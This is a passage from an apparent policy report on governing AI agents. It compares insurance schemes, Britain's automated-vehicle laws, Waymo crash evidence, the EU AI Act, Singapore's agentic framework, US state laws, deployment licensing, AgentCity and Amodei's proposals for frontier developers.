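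The same thing could easily happen with AI. If an insurer asks, "Do you limit refunds?", a shop whose gateway blocks every refund above $500 will say yes. So will a shop that has only told its agent not to exceed $500, and both would pay the same premium.

According to Tech Policy Press, insurers' concerns about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes demanded it but note that companies could leave old accounts unprotected. Insurers seem better at spreading a simple safeguard than at judging whether a complicated system is secure.

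Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of harm instead of waiting for insurers to make AI safe. CSIS thinks insurers could do better this time if they had shared records of incidents and independent inspections. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed inspectors for AI, sponsored the CSIS study. Both sides want better records of AI incidents, and Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database too.

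### Compulsory cover, mutual pools and state backing

A shop with assets of $100,000 would have little reason to buy insurance at $521,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law required it to be insured before using the agent, it would have to pay the premium, install the cap or give up the agent. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, partly so that victims can be sure of some compensation. Compulsory insurance would also reduce adverse selection, because careful companies couldn't leave the insurance pool.

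Compulsory insurance is unlikely to work without liability rules, because a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure against, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). If no insurer will offer cover, the requirement amounts to a ban. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow but deep requirement for frontier AI over a broad and shallow one. It also matters who provides the cover, because an insurer owned by the AI company would set money aside for claims but wouldn't bring in an outsider to judge the company's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up insurers of this kind.

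Companies could also insure one another. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual pools like the clubs that British shipowners began forming in 1855, when ordinary insurers wouldn't cover their new liabilities. Today, 12 such clubs insure over 90% of the world's large commercial ships. They inspect ships and set safety conditions. They also share claims above $10 million with one another and together buy further insurance for the largest ones.

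Afroze would start with separate insurance pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Organisations above a certain size would have to join, for instance those that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members with better safeguards would pay less, and victims could claim from the pool without proving fault. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. All the pools would share the next part, up to $500 million, and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) would cover the rest.

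Afroze argues that mutual ownership encourages safety because members pay for one another's losses. But in a pool of 100 equal members, a shop that removed its cap would bear only 1% of the resulting losses, or about $3,650 a year, while saving $43,800. The pool would therefore still need inspectors. Its members might also depend on the same few models, so one defect could produce claims from many of them at once, which seldom happens with ships.

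Governments could cover losses too large for any pool. Private insurers wouldn't cover American nuclear power stations on their own, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created several layers of cover. Each operator has private insurance, all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the federal government backs them. Trout and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which private cover would pay the first $500 million or so and an industry pool would provide tens of billions more. CSIS wants government money to come only after the industry's own, since developers would otherwise have less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

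AI would be harder to cover this way than nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may use a single AI model. The law would have to define which failures count as one catastrophe and who decides. The drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers argued was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

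## How British law joins the parts for automated vehicles

Two British Acts of Parliament together deal with what a self-driving car may do, who is responsible for it and who insures it. No law settles these questions in advance for a shop's refund agent. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay people hurt in a crash. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 controls which cars may drive themselves and where, and makes a company responsible for how they drive.

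Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation, so no crash has tested it. On paper, the two Acts cover all four parts of the architecture:

| Part | Refund agent | Self-driving car in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A $500 cap that a gateway enforces | Stated places and conditions, which the car itself may have to recognise |
| Mandate | Refund returns that meet the shop's terms | Take passengers where they ask, safely and legally |
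| Liability | Contracts, then the courts | The insurer pays victims, and a named company answers to the regulator |
| Insurance | The shop's choice | Compulsory for almost every vehicle |

### Permission for stated places and conditions

The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test. The vehicle must have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is watching the road in case they need to step in. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so the Act doesn't require a vehicle that never makes a mistake.

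A car could pass the test for motorways in dry weather but fail it for city streets at night, so the authorisation lists the locations and circumstances for each feature. This resembles least privilege, but the list doesn't physically stop a car from driving itself outside those limits. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests that the rules could also cover a vehicle's ability to recognise when the weather or the type of road is outside its limits.

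Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. This entity should be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The department wants it to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. It might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance. A public register will name the entity for each authorisation.

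Some vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody, and a licensed operator must oversee those journeys and respond to problems. One company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity, but the law keeps the two roles separate. If a driverless taxi stops on a level crossing because its software misread the signals, the self-driving entity is responsible. If the taxi sent an alert and the operator's staff ignored it, the regulator can act against the operator.

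### The person who has handed over the driving

In other vehicles, somebody has to sit in the driving seat in case they have to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way it drives. They must be awake, sober and licensed, but they don't have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone.

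This immunity directly addresses the problem of the moral crumple zone. A user-in-charge who is legally reading the news when the car runs a red light has done nothing wrong, so the law does not hold them responsible for it.

When the car needs to hand back control, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set time to take over. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 310 metres. The 2024 Act doesn't set a figure, and a draft UN regulation would leave manufacturers to justify their own. Once the time runs out, the user-in-charge is responsible again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The car must still deal safely with a user-in-charge who doesn't respond, and if it fails to, they keep the immunity for what follows.

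The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a user-in-charge who walks away from a car after it has parked illegally. It doesn't protect somebody who tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself outside its authorised limits.

### One crash from claim to sanction

Suppose the 2024 Act is fully in force. A car is driving itself on a motorway, as it is authorised to do, when it brakes too late and hits a motorcyclist, whose losses come to £200,000. The owner is in the driving seat, using the built-in screen.

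1. The motorcyclist claims from the car's insurer. Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, it is enough that the car caused the accident while driving itself and that the motorcyclist suffered damage as a result. Nobody has to prove that the owner was careless or that the software was defective. If the owner is hurt too, they can claim in the same way.
2. The insurer pays the £200,000. If the motorcyclist was a quarter to blame, for example for riding without lights, the insurer pays £150,000.
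3. The insurer tries to get its money back. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains, it can claim against anyone else who was liable under existing law, such as the manufacturer of a defective braking system.
4. The regulator looks for the cause. It can demand documents, require the company to produce staff for interview (even staff who work abroad), and search premises with a warrant.
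5. Independent inspectors carry out a separate investigation, like those that follow air and rail accidents. They establish causes and don't assign blame.
6. The regulator decides whether to penalise the company or restrict its cars.

The third step involves the hard legal argument. The insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness, but it is better placed to do so than an injured motorcyclist, because it has lawyers, sees many similar crashes, and may have a right to the car's records. If it can't prove either, it bears the loss and eventually passes it on to car owners through their premiums. The developer would then have less reason to fix the brakes, unless insurers charge more for cars that run its software.

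Under the 2018 Act, an insurer can refuse to compensate its own customer if the crash happened because the customer failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay the motorcyclist, but it can recover that money from the customer.

Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, regardless of that hypothetical person's state of mind. The regulator can therefore decide on sanctions without considering what the software intended. This test also avoids the problem that software has no legal duties to break.

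The regulator can order the company to change its practices, compensate road users or pay a fine. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, or suspend it while it investigates a suspected one. An authorisation can cover every car of one type, so the regulator could stop all of them from legally driving themselves before a shared defect causes a second crash.

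The heaviest penalties are for hiding information. Anyone who gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds information it has required, can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of crash and a crash of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is also guilty. These offences counter the incentive that ordinary liability gives developers to keep quiet about near misses.

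### Careful and competent drivers

The 2024 Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that cars could meet this one.

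The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, and taking care around people who are most at risk in a collision. Developers could use simulations, track tests and driving on real roads to show that a car meets these principles. Two government agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles.

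The draft doesn't set a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department's main reason is that early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower, which would take twelve cars 1,000 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year.

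The department therefore assumes, plausibly but without proof, that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers. A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles one roundabout well can usually handle the next, but software may fail on a roundabout that looks easy to us. The transport secretary will have to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform, which would eventually show whether the assumption holds.

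### Permits, pilots and the timetable

No car can be authorised until Parliament has approved the safety principles. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system.

A separate permit scheme for passenger services started earlier. Transport minister Simon Lightwood announced the regulations in April 2026 in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, and they took effect on May 15. Permits can last up to five years. The scheme began without the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

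Uber and the British developer Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service on September 3, but not under the new scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit in the driving seat, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey even while the software drives. The user-in-charge rules are meant to end this arrangement. The service has only 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). At the time of the launch, no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. The cars still carried drivers in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

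A permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). By October, TfL had not published the guidance it would use to decide, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself and to limit fleet sizes. A fleet limit would mainly address congestion, but it would also limit the damage from a fault shared by all the cars, much as a daily cap on refunds limits losses.

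### What the driverless crash figures show

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. The Department for Transport's consultation describes two studies:

| | Waymo's crash study | Insurance claims study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025 | 25.3 million miles |
| Compared with | Human drivers | The overall driving population |
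| Results | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 92% fewer that injured pedestrians; 82% fewer that injured cyclists | 88% fewer claims for property damage; 92% fewer for bodily injury |
| Waymo's role | Did the research | Supplied the data |

These differences are large, and the evidence for them is stronger because insurance claims and crash records agree. But Waymo was involved in both studies, and the department warns that other companies' cars may do worse.

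British law also requires a harder comparison, with careful and competent drivers rather than average ones. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as the average driver. Waymo's 85% reduction would then shrink to 70%. It would disappear only if these drivers had 85% fewer serious crashes than average. British roads are also a harder test because Britain has less than half as many deaths per mile as the United States. The draft principles therefore require any comparison with human drivers to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

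These studies provide little evidence about deaths because deaths are so rare. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would average less than one over 56.7 million miles.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better driving software. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, expands to new areas in stages, and has staff who can advise a car remotely. Its study compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, which removes some of the advantage of driving on easier streets. Remote advice probably does little in the last second before a collision, because a person needs time to understand the situation, but it may get a stuck car out of a dangerous place. Staged expansion matters more, because the figures come only from places where Waymo thought its cars were ready, so they can't show how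 the same software would perform on a London street where it has never driven. If a company later moves to a new city or cuts its remote staff, the old figures become weaker evidence, even if the software hasn't changed.

Crash figures also leave out some kinds of harm. A car that blocks an ambulance, for example, may never appear in them. The London committee heard about cars that hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres or had awkward encounters with emergency services. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee was not convinced that American results would carry over to London.

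### From cars to general-purpose agents

A car only drives, so regulators can list the roads and weather in which it may do so, and an examiner can judge whether it drove well. The refund agent is fairly similar, because its task is narrow and its terms are written down. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then edit a company's accounts, and nobody could list the "locations and circumstances" for everything its users may ask. Its abilities also change whenever a deployer connects a new tool. Even for cars, the Department for Transport is still asking when a software update should require a new authorisation, and AI developers may replace an agent's whole model within a few months.

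Crashes are also easy to count because they leave damaged cars, injured people and police reports. Miles driven provide a common measure of exposure. But an agent's errors can go unnoticed, like the false tip in Philadelphia. Agent tasks also have no obvious equivalent of the mile, since one may be a weather query and the next a $1,000,000 payment.

British drivers have had to insure against injuring other people since 1930, so the 2018 Act only had to extend that cover to crashes the software causes, and insurers had decades of claims to work from. No such compulsory insurance exists for AI agents, and many insurers are excluding AI from companies' existing policies. The Act also covers only injuries and property damage, so a similar law for the refund agent would give nothing to the traders who lost $1,000,000.

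## Proposals for overseeing AI deployment

In most industries, a company can deploy an AI agent without asking anyone's permission. Proposals to change this differ on who decides whether a system is safe enough, when and on what evidence they decide, whether they can stop the system, and who pays for the checks.

Suppose the shop has a second agent that sorts job applications. A rule about deployment covers what the agent does in the shop, including who reviews its rejections. A rule about developers covers the model the agent runs on, which thousands of other businesses may also use. The developer doesn't know how each shop uses its model, and the shop can't see how the developer trained it, so each kind of rule could cover what the other misses.

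### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets credit, and keeping transport networks safe. The hiring agent would be high-risk. The refund agent probably wouldn't, and the main requirement would be to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

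The Act splits the work of human oversight between two parties. The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, has to design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. The deployer, here the shop, has to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that the data it enters is relevant and representative
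- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them
- stop using the system, and alert the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system is putting people at risk.

Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effects on people's rights before they start.

An employee with no power to overrule the hiring agent wouldn't satisfy these rules, so the rules should make moral crumple zones less common. But the Act doesn't limit how many applications one person may review, and a trained reviewer with 29 seconds for each may still catch very few errors.

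None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher has since updated, the rules now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards companies would use to comply. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

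The provider of a hiring system will usually assess its own compliance before selling the system. National authorities can investigate afterwards and order an unsafe system off the market. Critics worry about paper compliance, in which a company produces the right documents without making its system safer. The system's logs partly address this concern because they record what the system did rather than what the company intended, but they help only if someone reads them.

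Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts somebody else's system to a high-risk use. With a general-purpose agent, one instruction is enough to do this. A manager who tells a shop's AI office assistant to rank 200 job applications may have unknowingly made the shop a provider.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, also reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A supplier with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them €24 to €40, while a small firm that builds a hiring tool for itself has to pay all of it. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the 2026 amendment simplified some obligations for smaller organisations. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a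 Frozen Problem*, still considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Nobody can yet test either side's predictions, because the duties haven't begun.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a lighter approach in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework deals specifically with agents, applies mainly to the companies that deploy them, and is voluntary. It has four parts:

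1. Assess the risks in advance and limit them, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools, data and independence.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, partly by deciding which actions need human approval.
3. Use technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as testing before launch and monitoring afterwards.
4. Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

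The shop would already be following much of this framework with its refund agent. The $500 cap belongs to the first part, the rule about holding doubtful refunds to the second, and the gateway to the third. Companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework.

A careless company can ignore a voluntary framework, but the authority can revise it quickly, and small companies can adopt the parts that suit them without paying for a formal assessment. The framework could also gain some force indirectly if courts treated it as a description of reasonable care, or if insurers asked for it. It will produce little evidence about its effects, because nobody has to report whether they followed it or what went wrong.

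### State laws for American developers

The main US state laws on advanced AI regulate developers rather than deployments. They apply mostly to companies that build the most capable models and have over $500 million in annual revenue, so the shop has no duties under them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

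A developer writes its own framework, so it could satisfy the law with an undemanding one. Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, though a yearly audit will miss a lot when a company releases a new model every two months.

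The deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the company learns of it, so a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face breach sooner. California's definition of a critical incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the refund agent could lose $1,000,000 without anyone having to report it.

California's law is the only one of the three in force, and it took effect less than a year ago. Observers can check whether companies publish frameworks and file reports, but they will need much longer to learn whether doing so prevents accidents.

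### A licence for each deployment

None of these laws directly settles whether the shop may use this hiring agent for this job. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that this is the gap in AI regulation. An aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before it can fly, whereas the usual AI audit produces a report that binds nobody. Saparning proposes a licence for each high-risk deployment, covering the model together with its data, permitted actions, human reviewers, off switch and purpose. The same model could therefore be licensed for one hospital but not another.

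The hiring agent would go through these steps:

1. The shop describes the deployment and submits evidence, such as test results, reports of simulated attacks and a monitoring plan. The system stores a hash of each document to expose later changes.
2. Software checks that every required kind of evidence is present. If something is missing, the application fails or goes to a person.
3. The deployment gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (effects on outsiders, including discrimination), control and auditability.
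4. Each score has to reach a threshold for that country and kind of use. The result is approval, approval with conditions, or refusal.
5. An approved deployment gets a signed certificate with an expiry date, which insurers and regulators can check automatically. The regulator can suspend or revoke it after an incident or a change in the system.

Suppose every threshold is 70 and the hiring agent scores 85 for risk, 80 for alignment, 75 for externality, 90 for control and 60 for auditability. Its average is 78, but it fails because its auditability score is below 70. This is sensible, because good test results can't make up for missing logs. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold, so a score of 75 ± 8 would also fail.

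The scores are the weak point. Saparning defines risk as expected harm, but higher scores are better in the formula, so 100 is presumably the safest score. More seriously, a precise-looking number can hide how little anyone knows about severe errors. Few applicants could show the millions of requests handled without a severe error that are needed to rule such errors out, so a risk score of 85 would mostly reflect ordinary errors.

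Saparning claims that tying the licence to stored evidence prevents paper compliance. This does make it harder to claim tests that never took place or to rewrite a report after an accident. But a test report can have a valid hash and still be misleading, so inspectors would have to repeat some of the tests themselves.

A licensing system could also be very slow. If 10,000 licensed deployments each changed four times a year, and each change took one person two weeks to review, the regulator would need about 1,700 reviewers. It could reduce the load by approving certain changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for some planned updates to medical devices that use AI. A shop could then replace its model without a new licence if the new one passed the same tests and had no additional permissions. Advance approval works best where the architecture limits the harm,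 because the reviewer can rely on that limit staying the same when the model changes.

Saparning's licence is a specification that no regulator uses. The closest legal counterpart is probably Britain's scheme for authorising self-driving vehicles for stated places and conditions, which hasn't started either.

### Private bodies whose approval brings legal protection

Governments may not have enough experts to review thousands of AI systems. Under another proposal, they would license private bodies to review them, and developers that met a body's standard would get some protection from lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, originally took this form. The state's attorney general would have chosen the bodies, and developers they certified would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

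Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for inspection, and specialist bodies could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But legal protection also gives companies a reason to choose lenient inspectors. Suppose approval would save a developer $5 million a year in damages, and two bodies each charge $500,000 for an inspection. The developer will prefer the body that is more likely to grant approval, and a body that often refuses it will lose customers.

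An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence about this problem from outside AI. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of these factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

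A government could charge every AI developer a fee and choose the auditors itself, and Illinois could do this for its yearly audits. This might work less well for AI than for pollution audits, because an inspector can check a pollution reading by repeating it with the same instrument, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe.

Even with better auditors, the legal protection would still leave some victims without compensation. A developer might also ignore a danger that its auditor doesn't test for. Lawmakers could limit the protection to harms the auditor tested for, and remove it if the developer hid information. They could also require insurance or a compensation fund. There is no record yet of how AI companies behave under such a scheme. The nearest example in use is private certification for insurance, such as AIUC-1, which is new and doesn't protect anyone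 from lawsuits.

### Separation of powers among agents

A licence for one company's agent doesn't settle what happens when it works with other companies' agents. Suppose the shop's refund agent has to deal with a customer's agent and a courier's agent. No single owner can inspect all three or write rules for them. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose dividing power among agents, software and people:

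- **Agents make the rules.** They might vote that the shop pays once the courier has scanned the returned parcel. The rule becomes a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep.
- **Software carries them out.** It can act only within the contract, and it can freeze suspicious work without waiting for a person.
- **People settle disputes.** Every agent has a known owner, who gains or loses money depending on how the agent behaves.

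Agents may set budgets, deadlines and quality standards, but only people can change the basic rules, such as the minimum deposit and the number of votes a decision needs.

Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will behave acceptably. They draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's experiments, in which people shared a limited resource. Groups that couldn't communicate achieved 37% of the possible efficiency, while groups that could talk repeatedly and punish rule-breakers achieved 97% to 100%. In a later version with language models, agents reached 100% when they had agreements and penalties but did badly when they could only talk. These results give some support for letting agents make rules, provided that breaking them is penalized.

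The support for letting strangers' agents govern themselves on the open internet is weaker. A company that runs thousands of agents could outvote everyone else and write rules that suit it, which would be a new form of industry capture. Deposits make this more expensive, and the agents can't change the basic rules, but a rich company could still afford to outvote the others. Self-government could also fail with reasonable owners if most of their agents run on the same few models and make the same mistakes.

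The blockchain would show how the three companies' services connect, but not what happens inside each one. If the courier scans an empty parcel, the contract will pay the refund, and a person will have to find out what happened. Ruan and Zhang pre-registered their methods for an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents in a simulated economy. Even a very good result wouldn't show how well the system would work when owners have real money at stake.

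### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants governments to step in before a dangerous model reaches any deployer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei outlines a law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its main elements:

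1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
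4. A "speed limit" stops AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to develop the next one.
5. The government controls how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the auditors would also test the companies' security with simulated cyberattacks. For the fifth element, Amodei favours blocking models that pass a certain level of capability unless their safety improves to match. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, describes the result as close to a licence to train.

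The length of the waiting period strongly affects how many rounds of improvement a company can complete in a year. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. If nothing else slowed the company down, that would allow 26 rounds a year, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the law would allow four to six.

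David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but don't suit the many small custom models businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If each assessment cost $100,000, a company with 50 such models would pay $5 million, while a large developer might need only one assessment for a model that serves millions of people.

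A law limited to frontier developers would avoid most of that cost, since it wouldn't cover a business that adapts a small model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers could base the exemption on what a model can do instead of who built it, so that a small company's dangerous model would still need testing.

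*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Relying on liability avoids delays for harmless models but doesn't solve the problem of catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for. Amodei wants both liability and official approval. Parekh notes that under the plan, compliance wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, whereas private verification bodies would offer that protection in return for compliance.

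Capture can also happen slowly, when inspectors become too close to the companies they inspect. Parekh compares the embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who have a long and mixed record. Examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Even with full access to an AI company, evaluators would need somebody willing to act on what they find.

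Anthropic already follows parts of the plan voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These steps show that a leading developer can tolerate a short delay, but not how it would respond to an order it disagreed with. Amodei concedes that voluntary action isn't enough, because a single company that refuses could put the public at risk.

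The plan's political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders called for limits on the same day. Parekh reports that OpenAI's version gives the government no role in enforcing those limits. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton quotes a political scientist who expects President Trump to veto any such law.

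### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Governs | Who decides | When | Evidence | Power to stop | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Deployments and the systems' providers | Usually the provider, then national authorities | Before sale and during use | Technical documents, logs, incident reports | Authorities can order a system off the market | Provider and deployer |
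| Singapore's framework | Deployments | The deployer | Before and during use | The deployer's own tests | None beyond existing law | Deployer |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers | The developer, with outside auditors in Illinois | On publication, after incidents, and yearly in Illinois | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Mainly fines | Developer |
| Deployment licence | Deployments | A regulator or certifier | Before use and after changes | Stored documents and five scores | Refuse, suspend or revoke | Probably the deployer |
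| Private verification bodies | Mostly developers | A licensed private body | Before legal protection starts | The body's tests | Withdraw approval and protection | The company under inspection |
| AgentCity | Dealings between agents | Agents make rules, people settle disputes | Continuously | A public record | Freezes and penalties | The agents' owners |
| Amodei's plan | Developers | An agency or licensed testers | At training, internal use and release | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators | Block training, use or release | Probably the developer |

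The arrangements that grant the strongest powers to stop a system are the least tested. The EU's high-risk rules start in a year, and the deployment licence and Amodei's plan may never become law. California's law and Singapore's framework already exist, but neither lets an official switch off the refund agent.

Decision-makers will also need information from more than one company. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that no organisation or country can observe enough failures and near misses on its own. They want common formats for evidence, so that trusted organisations can combine records from many companies and countries without revealing trade secrets or personal data.

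If companies reported their AI systems' failures, a regulator could compare a developer's safety claims with what happened in the businesses that use its model, and could find out whether licensed deployments cause fewer losses than unlicensed ones. However, companies that fear lawsuits would be reluctant to report. Aviation has partly addressed this problem by offering pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A similar scheme for AI deployers would probably have to preserve victims' right to claim compensation, so that they don't bear the losses from failures that others learn from.

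## Whether architecture or better models should come first

Companies and regulators can focus on limiting what AI agents can do or on improving the models. The choice seems easy for the refund agent, because a cheap cap removes the $1,000,000 loss that a better model only makes rarer. Refunds are an unusually simple case because the shop can count the money it loses, and the agent can't lose more than the account holds. The choice is harder when errors can spread, stay hidden or cause irreversible harm.

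### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends largely on how people use a model, and that the model often lacks the information to judge that use. (Both later worked on Princeton's reliability study.) Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email sends people to a harmful website. The email may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a link, as an ordinary work email might, and the model writes it without any information about the website. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. But a scanner that checks links can catch the fraud no matter who wrote the email.

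The way Anthropic sells its strongest model fits this argument. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 instead. A request to look for flaws in a bank's software may read the same whether it comes from the bank or from a thief, so somebody has to check who is asking.

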